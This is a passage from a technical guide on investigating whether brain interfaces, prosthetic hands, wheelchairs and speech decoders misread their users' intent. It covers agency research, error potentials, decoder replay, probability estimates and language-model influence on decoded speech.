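| Shape and timing of the raw input | The system's own sensor recorded it, and the person may have been pushing against the machine | The literal command, and whether it was a slip |
| Corrective actions just afterwards | The person may have been reacting to what the machine did | Whether the result was unwanted |
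| Habitual use | The person learned the habits on this machine, and its log may be the only record of them | What the person usually means by an input |
| The person's own account | What the person saw the machine do can alter it, and so can fear of blame | Every level, but weakly |

Independent evidence is often vague. If the man texted his wife "on my way down" a minute before the collision, the message supports his claim that he was heading for the lift, but it doesn't show which side of the visitor he meant to pass on. The investigator has to work down the list until something is detailed enough to answer the question, and check it against everything higher up. Two readings from the same sensor should not count as separate evidence, because one fault could produce both. For example, a loose connection in the joystick's sensor could produce signals that look like a push to the left and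 a quick reversal.

People usually look where they are about to steer or reach. If the hospital's camera shows the man looking at the gap to the visitor's left, that supports his account, but if he is looking at her, he could have been either avoiding her or aiming at her. A gaze label from the machine's own camera should rank much lower than the video.

Habits are useful mainly for comparison. George McGee's strikeouts, for example, show how he tended to respond to Autopilot's attention warnings, but not what he wanted while he was reaching for his phone.

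### How far to trust the person's account

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling an action and its effects. Brain interfaces let psychologists test how well this feeling matches a person's actual control, because software can break the link between the person's brain signals and the movement that follows.

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, taught fifteen healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clenching the left or right hand. An electrode cap recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). After each attempt, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control of the cursor. In some trials, the experimenters delayed the cursor, reversed its direction or moved it at random.

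Among the eight people in the first experiment, 84 per cent of answers were yes when the cursor followed the decoder without added delay, and 58 per cent when it lagged by 3.75 seconds. When the cursor went the opposite way, 20 to 34 per cent were yes. When it moved randomly, with no connection to anyone's brain activity, participants across both experiments still claimed control in 39 per cent of trials on average, with wide differences between individuals.

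The best predictor of a yes answer was how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction the participant intended. How accurately the decoder had read the participant's brain signals made almost no further difference. So people claimed random movements as their own when these happened to go the right way, and disowned movements that their brain signals had produced but that arrived late.

Practice and bodily sensation may make people more accurate. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man with paralysed hands who had used an implant in his motor cortex for two years. The system decoded which of four hand movements he was attempting and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce it, while a screen over his arm showed a virtual hand. In roughly half of the 844 trials, the experimenters made him see the opposite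 movement, feel it, or both.

When he had only the picture to go on, he claimed 94 per cent of the matching movements and 5 per cent of the opposite ones. With only the feeling, he claimed 98 and 9 per cent. He was much less consistent when sight and feeling conflicted, claiming 69 per cent of movements that felt right but looked wrong and 52 per cent of those that looked right but felt wrong. His average confidence was 84 out of 100 when both matched, and between 55 and 59 when they conflicted. These results come from one unusually experienced user, but they suggest that investigators should ask people how sure they are and what they could feel as well as see.

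Bertoni, Noel and colleagues reanalysed his conflicting trials in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025). His answers correlated with the phase of a rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before his hand moved. He might therefore claim one movement and disown an identical one, depending partly on the state of his brain beforehand. Bertoni and colleagues found a similar correlation in thirty healthy people.

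The man's sense of timing was unreliable too. He watched a fast clock and reported when his hand had moved. His median report was about 0.5 seconds too early for movements he had willed and 0.38 seconds too early for movements that the stimulator triggered at random. Errors this large could reverse the order of events in a witness's account, so an investigator should take the order from synchronised logs where possible.

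Assistance creates a further difficulty because it often makes people feel more in control while overruling them. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had seventeen students steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. The students were not told that in half of the trials the computer ignored many key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. When the dot responded after 0.4 or 0.7 seconds, they reported more control with this help than without it. When the delay was 0.1 seconds, they steered well enough on their own, and the help did not change their ratings.

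Knowing about the help may not remove its effect on people's sense of agency. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes earlier work in which people's judgements of agency followed their performance even when they knew that outside factors had largely produced it. Fake successes also raised agency ratings in *Mine Works Better*. Users of a robotic avatar rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded to 80 per cent of their attempts, and at 4.6 when experimenters added sham responses to bring the rate to 90 per cent.

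How much control people actually have still affects how much they feel. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, participants' ratings rose steeply with the share of a cursor's movement they controlled. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) likewise found, in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, that people with less control over a robotic hand felt less agency. The person's account is therefore worth having, but it is least reliable in the situations that lead to disputes, where the machine did part of the work or the result differed from what the person wanted.

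These findings suggest that people tend to claim a machine's acts when the result suits them and to disown their own acts when the result is late or wrong. Exoskeleton users could plausibly disown their own movements too. In *Sense of Agency in Brain-Computer Interface-Controlled Lower-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, Zhao, Li and Rau (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a step the patient started can still feel machine-made if the assistance comes late or is too strong.

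Some people blame themselves for a machine's errors. *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, by Vlek, van Acken and colleagues, describes a pilot in which six students thought they were controlling an on-screen hand through an EEG cap. They were actually watching short films in which the hand made the requested gesture 90 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The students rated their control at 5 out of 7 on average. One said of a wrong gesture, "I think I did something wrong a few times."

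Six students are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a reason to be careful with confessions. Vlek and colleagues imagine a man whose brain-controlled robot hand spills hot coffee on someone. He might admit to being distracted and accept a charge of negligence, even though the interface had failed. An apology at the scene is weak evidence for the same reason.

In most of these experiments, participants already knew what they were supposed to want, so the results concern who people think caused a movement, not how well they remember their intent. Vlek and colleagues describe one exception, in which people who were asked to try to move a line on a screen later reported having moved it deliberately, although the animation was pre-recorded. No participant in any of the experiments faced a lawsuit, and the prospect of one would presumably make people more inclined to disown what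 they did.

An interviewer can reduce these errors by asking about the goal before mentioning what the machine did or showing the person any video or log. "What were you trying to do?", "What did you do with the stick?" and "What did you see the chair do?" should be separate questions. "Did you do that?" combines all three, and the answer may mean only that the person did or did not want the result.

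### Error-related potentials

An error-related potential is a small change in the brain's electrical activity after someone perceives an error. In theory, it could provide evidence that a person did not want what happened, without relying on their account. *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chen and Lin) summarises its timing. After people notice they have responded wrongly, the signal dips at about 80 milliseconds and then rises between 200 and 500 milliseconds. A related response appears about 250 milliseconds after they see something unexpected happen around them.

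The response is small compared with the rest of the brain's activity, so researchers see it most clearly by averaging many trials. To detect it in a single trial, they record someone's EEG during many known errors and non-errors, extract the signal just after each event, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Single-trial detectors that use scalp electrodes commonly classify around 70 to 80 per cent of cases correctly, but their accuracy varies widely between people.

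An error signal that is sometimes wrong can still help a robot. Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot search a grid for a target that the user could see and the robot could not. With a simulated error signal that was right 70 per cent of the time, the robot finished 14.1 per cent faster than without one. With real users, it finished 14.9 per cent faster. The robot could recover from a wrong signal because another came at the next step, whereas an investigator has only one accident to work with.

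Suppose a decoder misreads one command in ten, and an error detector is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the command was misread. Out of 1,000 commands, the decoder misreads 100, and the detector flags 70 of them. It also flags 270 of the 900 that the decoder read correctly. Only 70 of the 340 flagged commands, or about 21 per cent, were misread. That is about twice the original 10 per cent, but far too low for a flag alone to establish that the decoder misread a command.

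Even a perfect detector would not show what the person was reacting to. The users in the grid experiment gave the robot no movement commands, so it could not misread any, and the error signal stood for disapproval of the robot's last step. Wang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers detected the response to a robotic arm halting unexpectedly. In the corridor, the man's brain might respond in much the same way to a misread push, to a blending failure after a correct reading, or to the visitor's cry of pain.

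Precise timing can help show what he was reacting to. If the chair veered a second before the collision and the response came a quarter of a second after the veer, he was reacting to the movement, not the impact. That would support his claim that he hadn't wanted the movement, but the fault could still lie in the decoder, the arbitration or a motor. A response shortly after his own push, before the chair moved, would suggest that he had noticed a slip. If the veer and the collision were only a tenth of a second apart, an investigator could not tell which one he was reacting to.

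A missing brain response proves little, because the detector may have failed or the person may not have noticed the error, as when a driver is looking for a phone on the floor. Most devices don't record brain activity, so this evidence will usually be available only for brain interfaces whose electrodes can pick up the response.

### Telling a slip from a deliberate act

People often reverse a slip as soon as they notice it, but a reversal may also be a response to the machine, so its timing matters. People need roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. Suppose the man pushes the stick left at 10.00 seconds and pulls it back at 10.20, and the chair begins to turn at 10.30. He can't have been reacting to the turn, so he probably noticed that his hand had done the wrong thing. If he pulls back at 10.80 instead, he had time to react to the turn, and he may have been correcting a slip,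 fighting the chair or changing his mind.

People's hands can react to a slip even when their account of it is wrong. In 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy text while software secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted others. The typists tended to take what appeared on the screen to be their own typing, but their fingers slowed after errors they had made and not after those the software had inserted. A pause after an input may therefore be better evidence of a slip than the person's memory of it.

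The timing of a person's inputs in the seconds before an action can also help show whether they intended it. Stafford (2014) reports that skilled typists did not speed up or slow down before an error, but the timing of their keystrokes became more variable. He interprets this as a loss of control, similar to a lapse in concentration. The pattern comes from comparing many errors, so unsteady timing before one joystick push would be only weak evidence that the push was a mistake.

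The investigator needs a record of the person's ordinary inputs to judge whether one was unusual. If the man's last hundred left turns took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to reach full deflection, and the push before the collision took 0.05 seconds, a spasm or a knock to the arm becomes more likely. If the push looks like all his others, he probably meant to push the stick, but he may have been wrong about what that would do.

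People don't correct some slips because they don't realise they have made them. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may press harder when the car speeds up. A sip-and-puff user who has misremembered which breath means "stop" may repeat the wrong one with increasing force. Both inputs look deliberate, so persistence doesn't prove that the person wanted the result.

An input is more likely to have been intended if it is consistent with the person's goal. Accelerating fully into the wall of a parking space serves no likely purpose, whereas braking there would. The investigator has to establish the goal from other evidence first, because inferring it from the input and then checking the input against it would be circular. Deliberate harm tends to need several inputs that make sense together. If the visitor stepped aside and the man steered after her twice, a spasm would be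 a poor explanation.

### When intent was vague, changed or came from the machine

The man may not have decided which side to pass on. He may have nudged the stick left to see what the visitor would do. If so, he had not settled on an immediate act, and the question of whether the decoder misread it has no answer. He still had a goal, which did not include hitting her. The investigator can list the outcomes he would have accepted, such as passing on either side or stopping, and check whether the system planned one of them. Ambiguous written requests to AI assistants raise the same problem.

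Intent can also change faster than a device can respond. Bertoni and colleagues report that the decoder took an average of 1.2 seconds after the start signal to register the implanted man's attempts. Suppose someone using a robotic arm wants to grasp a cup, but sees steam at 10.0 seconds and decides against it. The arm closes at 10.8 seconds. The decoder may have correctly read an intent that no longer existed. The investigator should record a time for each intent and compare the decoder's estimate with what the person wanted when they produced the signal it read. If the two match, the delay is a more likely cause than a misreading, and a faster way to cancel might have prevented the harm.

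What looks like the user's intent sometimes comes partly from the machine. In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) discuss spelling devices for severely paralysed people in which an algorithm chooses some of the letters to improve accuracy and speed. They suggest giving the user final authority over the result. This is sensible, but a user's approval is evidence that they accepted a sentence, not that they would have written it.

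Suppose a patient has spelled "I want to st", intending "I want to stay at home". The device suggests "I want to stop treatment", and the patient accepts. An investigator should find out what the patient had said or written about stopping treatment before the suggestion appeared, how long they took to approve it, and how much effort rejecting it would have taken. If spelling the sentence letter by letter takes three minutes and the patient approves almost every suggestion within a second, the approval is weak evidence of intent. It is much stronger evidence if the patient had been discussing stopping treatment with their family for weeks.

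Later statements also need care, because a suggestion may have changed what the person wants, even though the new wish would be just as real. The investigator should record what the person wanted before the suggestion, the suggestion, and the person's response as separate facts. If the person had no preference beforehand and adopted the suggestion, it would be misleading to say that the machine read their intent correctly, because there was no intent to read before the suggestion.

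### Writing an undecided finding

When the evidence can't decide between two explanations, the report should name both and explain what would have separated them. It should not fall back on the decoder's estimate because that is the only entry in the log, or on "user error" because nobody has found a fault in the machine. It should also distinguish between having no evidence that someone meant harm and having evidence that they did not. A finding for the corridor might read:

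The evidence does not establish whether the user meant to steer left. The log contains three readings, one second apart, with the stick to the left. Either a deliberate turn or a muscle spasm could have produced these readings. The user says he was steering around the visitor, and nothing contradicts him, but he gave this account after seeing the log. A faster recording of the stick would probably have distinguished the two. We found no evidence that he meant to hit her. The finding that the two steering commands cancelled each other out does not depend on whether he meant to steer left.

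Leaving the user's intent undecided affects only some findings. In the example, the investigator can't say whether the decoder misread the user without knowing whether he meant to steer left, but can still confirm the blending failure from the logged commands.

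## Testing whether a prosthesis or brain interface misread its user

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a prosthetic hand is carrying hot coffee across her kitchen when the hand opens and the coffee scalds her son. She says she was trying to hold on. The hand's log shows that its decoder output "open" just before the fingers moved. As is typical in such cases, the only record of what her muscles did is the signal the decoder used.

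The investigator should first check that a muscle signal opened the hand, because if something else did, the decoder did not misread the user's muscles. Some of Össur's i-Limb hands can also be controlled by gesture, phone app or proximity. Ottobock, another manufacturer, describes fingers that yield automatically when they bump into something. A manual for one of its electric hands warns that strong electromagnetic sources, such as shop security systems, can make the hand malfunction.

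### From muscle signal to grip

A myoelectric hand responds to electrical activity in the muscles that remain in the arm. *The neurophysiology of sensorimotor prosthetic control* describes how different contractions can control different actions, such as opening the hand or bending the elbow, and how a stronger contraction can produce a faster movement. Control can be unreliable when the remaining muscles give a weak signal. An electrode may also pick up activity from a neighbouring muscle (crosstalk).

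The simplest prosthetic hands have two electrodes, one over the muscles the wearer tenses to close the hand and one over those she tenses to open it. The hand responds to whichever signal crosses its threshold. Hands with more grips often use a classifier. It divides the signal into windows, typically about a fifth of a second long, and computes a few features of each, such as the average signal strength at each electrode. During calibration, the wearer makes each grip several times on request, and the software stores a typical pattern for each grip. In use, the classifier assigns each new window to the stored pattern it most resembles.

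Suppose the woman's prosthetic hand compares signal strength at two electrodes. In calibration, "open" averaged 2 and 8, "close" averaged 8 and 3, and rest averaged 1 and 1. In the kitchen, the electrodes read 4 and 6. That is 2.8 units from "open", 5.0 from "close" and 5.8 from rest, so the classifier outputs "open". But if all her calibration attempts at opening fell within 1 unit of their average, the kitchen reading resembled none of them. A basic classifier has no "none of these" output, so it picks the nearest category, however far away it is.

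### From neural signal to movement

A brain interface has many more inputs. The decoder that Golub, Yu and Chase used to move a cursor with brain signals, in a study described below, has the form

x_t = A·x_(t−1) + B·u_t + b

Here x_t is the cursor's position and velocity at step t, and u_t is the recorded nerve cell activity. A carries over motion from the previous step, B assigns each recorded unit a push in some direction, and b is a constant. The cursor's movement depends on the sum of these pushes, so if one electrode starts recording noise, the cursor will drift in that electrode's assigned direction, whatever the user wants.

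Newer decoders replace the equation with a neural network. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who used an implant with 256 electrodes at home almost every day for 19 months. One network turned his brain signals into a cursor velocity every 10 milliseconds. A separate decoder handled clicks, and the computer clicked only if "click" was the more likely interpretation of his signals for a large enough share of a 70-millisecond window.

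The man could change that share himself with an on-screen sensitivity setting. If such a user accidentally clicks "pay", the investigator needs to know the setting, because a very high sensitivity lets through brief errors that a lower one would have blocked.

### Replay, comparison, inspection and retest

The first test is to replay the recorded signal through a copy of the decoder with its parameters fixed as they were at the time of the incident. The output should match the log. If it doesn't, the investigator probably has the wrong version or is missing some data, and should fix that before going further.

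An exact replay can require a lot of data. The speech decoder that Card and colleagues built scales each signal using statistics from the previous 5 to 20 utterances and keeps retraining during the day. It also shows words live as the user tries to speak, then recomputes the whole sentence when he stops. A listener could act on live words that the final text no longer contains, so an investigator should replay both stages.

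A matching replay shows that the investigator has reproduced the decoder's calculation, but not whether the woman wanted to open her hand. The investigator can then change one element of the replay at a time. If the decoder no longer outputs "open" when the second electrode's signal is set to its usual level during carrying, that electrode needs a closer look.

The investigator should next compare the signal with the calibration data. A signal in the middle of her calibrated "open" attempts suggests that she tensed the muscles for opening, deliberately or by mistake. A signal far from every calibrated grip, like the kitchen reading, makes a misreading more likely. The investigator should also find out how she was sitting or standing during calibration.

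The third thing to check is the electrodes, and someone should photograph their position before the user takes off the socket. A sudden jump at one electrode suggests a loose contact, while a resting level that rises slowly over an hour suggests sweat or a shifting socket. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* (Bergeron, Iorio-Morin and colleagues, 2023) explains that in implants, shifts of a fraction of a millimetre are enough to change the signal.

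Investigators should measure the resulting drift, since it can be small. Card and colleagues compared the pattern of speech activity across electrodes on different days, scoring identical patterns 1 and unrelated ones 0. In three of the four electrode groups, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart.

The last step is to retest the user in the same posture and with the same load. Holding a full cup away from the body tenses muscles that may have been slack during calibration, so the woman should carry a cup of cold water of the same weight along the same route, with the frozen decoder running. She should sometimes try to hold on and sometimes try to open the hand, because the investigator needs both error rates. Each needs many repetitions. If the hand never opens by mistake in 100 attempts to hold on, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent,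 and it takes about 300 attempts without an error to show that the rate is probably below 1 per cent.

Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) show in *Don't put words in my mouth* that how often a decoder wrongly reports speech can depend heavily on test conditions. They trained a decoder for each of five people who had temporary electrodes on the surface of the brain as part of their epilepsy treatment. The training used signals recorded while the person spoke seven syllables (do, re, mi and so on) or rested. The decoders misclassified 0.72 per cent of rest periods as speech. When the participants silently watched and listened to a woman saying the same syllables, the decoders reported speech 36.6 per cent of the time on average, with individual rates from 4 to 93 per cent.

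Hearing speech explained only part of the increase. The decoder also reported speech in 23 per cent of the pauses during the listening task. Some participants had done the listening and speaking tasks on different days. When Schippers and colleagues adjusted for each task's resting level, the rates fell to 21 per cent during listening and 7.5 per cent during the pauses. So if a decoder had produced words because a nurse was talking, a retest in a quiet room might not reveal the error. All the participants could speak normally, so the rates may differ in paralysed users.

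| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Replay does not reproduce "open" | Wrong software version, missing parameters or an incomplete log |
| Signal closely matches her calibrated "open" | She tensed the opening muscles, deliberately or by a slip |
| Signal is unlike any calibrated grip | A misreading |
| "Open" depends on one abnormal electrode | A loose contact, crosstalk or drift |
| Hand opens by mistake again with the cup, but not without it | A misreading in conditions that calibration did not cover |

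### How likely is it that she meant to open the hand?

The retest provides error rates, which the investigator can combine with how often the user would want to open her hand in that situation. In an example with invented numbers, the chance that she wanted to open her hand while carrying a full hot cup is 0.002. The decoder reports "open" 95 per cent of the time when she wants to open her hand and 1 per cent of the time when she doesn't.

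Out of 100,000 such moments, she would want to open the hand in 200, and the decoder would report "open" in 190 of those. In the other 99,800 she would want to hold on, but the decoder would report "open" in 998. She would have intended only 190 of these 1,188 "open" reports, or about 16 per cent. As with the detector of error-related potentials, false reports outnumber true ones, here because people rarely want to let go of a hot cup in mid-air.

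A neighbour saw the woman's other hand shoot out to catch the cup as the fingers opened, which is an independent sign of a misreading. If this reaction is four times as likely after a misreading as after an intended opening, the odds that she intended the opening fall from 190:998 to 190:3,992, and the probability falls to about 4.5 per cent. With a brain interface, an error-related potential could provide similar independent evidence if separate electrodes recorded it.

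A replay cannot play this role, because the same signal on the same frozen decoder will give "open" again whether or not she intended it. An investigator who counted the replay as a second, independent report of "open" would multiply the original odds by 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01) and wrongly raise the probability that she intended it from 16 per cent to about 95 per cent.

Running the signal through a better decoder can help, but the new result replaces the old one. If a decoder that detects 97 per cent of intended openings and wrongly reports an opening in only 0.2 per cent of other cases also gives "open", the probability that she intended it is about 49 per cent before considering the neighbour's evidence. Multiplying the evidence from both decoders would give about 99 per cent, but that is justified only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely when they use the same signal.

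The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If she wanted to open her hand in 2 per cent of such moments instead of 0.2 per cent, perhaps because she was about to set the cup down, the answer rises from 16 to 66 per cent. The investigator should explain where the starting figure comes from and give results for a range of values. All the rates must cover the same length of time. A hand that opens by mistake in 1 per cent of ten-second carries is fairly usable, but a hand with a 1 per cent chance of opening by mistake every tenth of a second would do so about every ten seconds.

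Even at 4.5 per cent, the remaining 95.5 per cent may not all be misreading, because the 1 per cent error rate may include slips. If coffee splashed her arm and she tensed the opening muscles in surprise, the decoder read her muscles correctly. The comparison with calibration data can help to separate slips from misreadings.

### When the user's model of the decoder is wrong

All four tests can find no fault even when the movement was not what the user wanted. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied one way this happens in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. They trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to targets using activity in the motor cortex. The monkeys reached nearly every target, usually in less than a second. But the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path, which could plausibly be explained by random noise in the brain or a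 lapse of attention.

Golub and colleagues proposed instead that each monkey had an internal model of the interface, a learned expectation of how its brain activity would move the cursor, and that this model was slightly wrong. They had some evidence that the monkeys were predicting the cursor's movement. What the monkeys saw took 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one and 133 in the other, yet both aimed from the cursor's current position rather than from where they had last seen it.

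To estimate the internal model, they used an equation of the same form as the decoder's but with its own values for A, B and b. They assumed that the monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it believed the cursor to be, and searched for the values that best fitted its brain activity. They then tested the fitted model on held-out trials, measuring error as the angle by which the cursor would have missed the target.

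Golub and colleagues found far smaller errors when they interpreted the brain activity through the monkey's model than through the real decoder. The mismatch between the model and the decoder explained about 65 per cent of the cursor error (70 per cent in one animal and 59 per cent in the other). When they fitted the model to the cursor's movements alone, it did not explain the errors, so an investigator with a log of only the cursor's path could not have found the mismatch this way.

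An invented example with two nerve cells illustrates such a mismatch. The decoder computes rightward speed as twice the activity of the first cell minus the activity of the second. The user has learned to act as if the speed were the first cell's activity minus the second's. To hold the cursor still, she produces an activity of 10 in each cell. By her model the speed is 0, but the decoder computes 10, and the cursor slides right onto "delete". She produced the signal she intended, and the decoder applied its equation correctly.

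The report should describe the mismatch and its possible causes, because calling it either a slip or a misreading would hide what produced it. The user may have had too little practice, a software update may have changed the decoder without anyone telling her, or the decoder may have retrained itself.

The method would be hard to apply to an accident because nobody assigned the user a target. An investigator could fit the user's model on calibration trials, where the targets are known, and then use it to interpret the signal from the accident. Golub and colleagues did not test this use, and they studied only two monkeys performing one simple task, so the result would help guide further investigation but would not be proof.

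### What a language model adds to decoded speech

Speech interfaces add another source of words that the user may not have chosen. In the system that Card and colleagues describe, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound, or phoneme, the man is trying to make. A language model then looks for likely sequences of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a larger one rescores the best candidates. In essence, each candidate sentence gets a score:

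score = log P(signal | words) + λ·log P(words)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain signal, and the second measures how common such a sentence is in the language. The weight λ sets how much the language model counts.

In another invented case, a man asks his carer for Zantac, a heartburn medicine, and the screen shows "Xanax", a sedative. The two names share most of their sounds. The brain signal fits "Zantac" three times better, but "Xanax" is ten times more common in the text used to train the language model. "Xanax" wins by 10 to 3 when λ is 1, and "Zantac" wins by 3 to 1 when λ is 0. The result flips when λ is about 0.48.

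*iPhoneme* (2026) describes a decoder for people with ALS. Most of the decoder's word errors came from brand names and words such as "barometric", because their sound sequences were missing from the language model's training data. The best settings gave the language model a weight of 1.0.

The best weight for the language model also depends on signal quality. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) compared the decoding of heard and imagined speech from magnetic recordings taken outside the head. Imagined speech needed more weight on the language model, probably because its brain signal was weaker. The experiment used only two poems and 13 trained musicians. If the pattern holds more widely, a system that adjusts the weight automatically will rely most on the language model when its user is tired or ill.

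*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) points out that a strong language model can hide a neural decoding error behind a plausible continuation, which can make the error hard to spot. One sentence from the ALS patient's home use reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He rated it "mostly correct", so at least one word was probably wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

An investigator can measure the language model's contribution by running the recorded signal several times:

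1. With λ at 0, keeping the string of phonemes. If it spells "Zantac", the language model changed the word. If it spells "Xanax", the error came earlier, or the man said "Xanax".
2. With random noise in place of the signal. If "Xanax" still appears, the brain signal contributed little to that word.
3. With the original settings, listing the rival sentences and their scores. A narrow win for "Xanax" would suggest that the device should have asked him to confirm it.

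Because these runs all use the same recording, they count as one piece of evidence about what he wanted, however many of them agree.

Published comparisons show how much language models improve accuracy overall. For a 2021 system with a 50-word vocabulary, *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) reports that the language model cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points, and *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists the final rate as 25.6 per cent. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin system got 61.5 per cent of characters right from the brain signal alone and 73.1 per cent with a language model, though the test was small and the margins of error overlap.

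A language model is not a defect in itself, and switching it off would probably cause more harm than it prevented. In *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) discuss it as a cause of lost user control, but they also cite the argument that it improves accuracy while neural decoding remains imperfect. They note that these systems don't tell users directly when an error has occurred, which makes its source hard to identify in practice. After harm occurs, investigators can look for the source by repeating the decoding with parts of the system switched off.

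Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish technical accuracy, where each stage correctly represents the one before it, from semantic accuracy, where the output matches what the user wanted to say. They argue that semantic accuracy is often hard to judge because people start a sentence with only a vague idea of its wording. A drug name is easier to judge, since the man probably knew which one he wanted before he tried to say it.

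### How accurate speech interfaces are

The ALS patient's decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right when he repeated sentences shown on a screen. In free use at home, he rated 53.3 per cent of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct without any correction. He corrected another 12.9 per cent and rated 26.1 per cent "mostly correct", by which he meant that about two thirds or more of the words were right. He rated the remaining sentences, nearly 8 per cent or about 14,000, as incorrect.

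Interfaces that decode inner speech, which the user only imagines saying, make more errors. *Inner speech in motor cortex* reports tests of three people with impaired speech, and *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* gives separate results for a small and a large vocabulary.

| System | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Prompted sentences, 125,000 words | 99.2% of words correct |
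| Card and colleagues | Free use at home, user's own ratings | 53.3% of sentences correct at once |
| *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* | Mandarin sentences, with language model | 73.1% of characters correct |
| *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* | Imagined sentences, 50 words | 14–33% word error |
| *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* | Imagined sentences, 125,000 words | 26–54% word error |

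An investigator should not use the 99.2 per cent word accuracy from the prompted test to judge a sentence from daily life. The man's home sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had a 99.2 per cent chance of being right and errors were independent, about 92 per cent of sentences that long would be fully correct. He reported that 53.3 per cent were, which corresponds to a word accuracy of about 94 per cent. This estimate is rough because his sentences varied in length, he rated them strictly, and an older decoder handled most of them. Even so, the estimated word error rate is about seven times the rate in the prompted test.

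The participant's ratings could be useful evidence. He gave them right after each sentence, usually before anyone had a reason to dispute it, and he said he pressed the wrong button less than 1 per cent of the time. But Card and colleagues could not independently check what he had meant to say. He could also switch on a privacy mode that saved nothing, so a sentence spoken in that mode would leave no signal to replay.

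Accuracy scores can also leave out words that the system cannot produce. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) gives the example of a user who may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A system that decodes 50 of them perfectly conveys the intended word 5 per cent of the time, while one that supports all 1,000 with 50 per cent accuracy does so half the time. The paper assumes that users don't attempt unsupported words. A user who does attempt one may get a different word, so the investigator should check early whether the disputed word was in the vocabulary.

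Replay may become harder as decoders improve. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a leading entry in a 2024 decoding competition. In that entry, ten networks each produced a sentence and a version of GPT-3.5 chose the final one. An entry for the 2025 competition used 29 networks. An investigator would need every network and the exact version of the language model to repeat such a result.

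### Reports of harm from unintended movement

Regulators have long known that powered limbs can move when their users don't want them to. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the DEKA robotic arm in 2014, it looked at measures to prevent or stop unintended movements, according to Today's Medical Developments.

Public reports of injuries caused by such misreadings are hard to find. FDA's *TPLC*, which summarises reports by device type, lists 12 reports on powered prosthetic hands from 2022 to 2026. None is coded as unintended movement. The coded problems include fire, charging faults, a battery fault and overheating, and the injuries include one blister. The page also lists a 2024 recall by Kinova without giving the reason.

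A prosthetic hand may have opened by mistake even though no report carries a code for it. One report is labeled "Patient Device Interaction Problem", which could cover many things, and another has too little information to classify. The written descriptions in the reports may be more informative than the codes. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that these reports describe suspected events and that reporting is voluntary for patients and doctors. A wearer who drops a cup may well blame herself and not report it.

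Implant reports have the same limits. *New Onset Tinnitus after High-Frequency Spinal Cord Stimulator Implantation* found a report of a patient whose limbs moved uncontrollably during an MRI scan. This kind of stimulator sends electrical pulses to treat pain and does not decode what the patient wants to do, so the movement was not a misreading. The article also warns that reporting is too incomplete and biased to determine how often such events happen.

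No publicly known investigation has determined whether a prosthetic hand or brain interface that injured someone had misread its user. The individual tests for misreading are well established in laboratories, but nobody has publicly shown that they can resolve a dispute over an injury.

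## Measuring what the combination of commands contributed

Even when a decoder has read its user correctly, a blending failure may have caused the harm. To find out, an investigator has to determine what each command would have done on its own. Counterfactual replay does this by rerunning the recorded event in a simulator with one element changed.

### Four runs of one event

In an invented example, a powered wheelchair rolls towards a pillar. Measured from the chair's straight-ahead line, with positive numbers to the right, the pillar spans −0.4 to +0.4 metres. The user steers to pass it at +0.8 metres, and the machine steers to pass it at −0.8. If α is the machine's share of control, the averaged command takes the chair past the pillar at

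y = (1 − α)·0.8 + α·(−0.8) = 0.8 − 1.6α

| Run | Position at the pillar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual combination, α = 0.5 | 0 m | Hits the middle |
| User's command alone, α = 0 | +0.8 m | Clears it by 0.4 m |
| Machine's command alone, α = 1 | −0.8 m | Clears it by 0.4 m |
| Different rule: follow the user unless his route is unsafe | +0.8 m | Clears it by 0.4 m |

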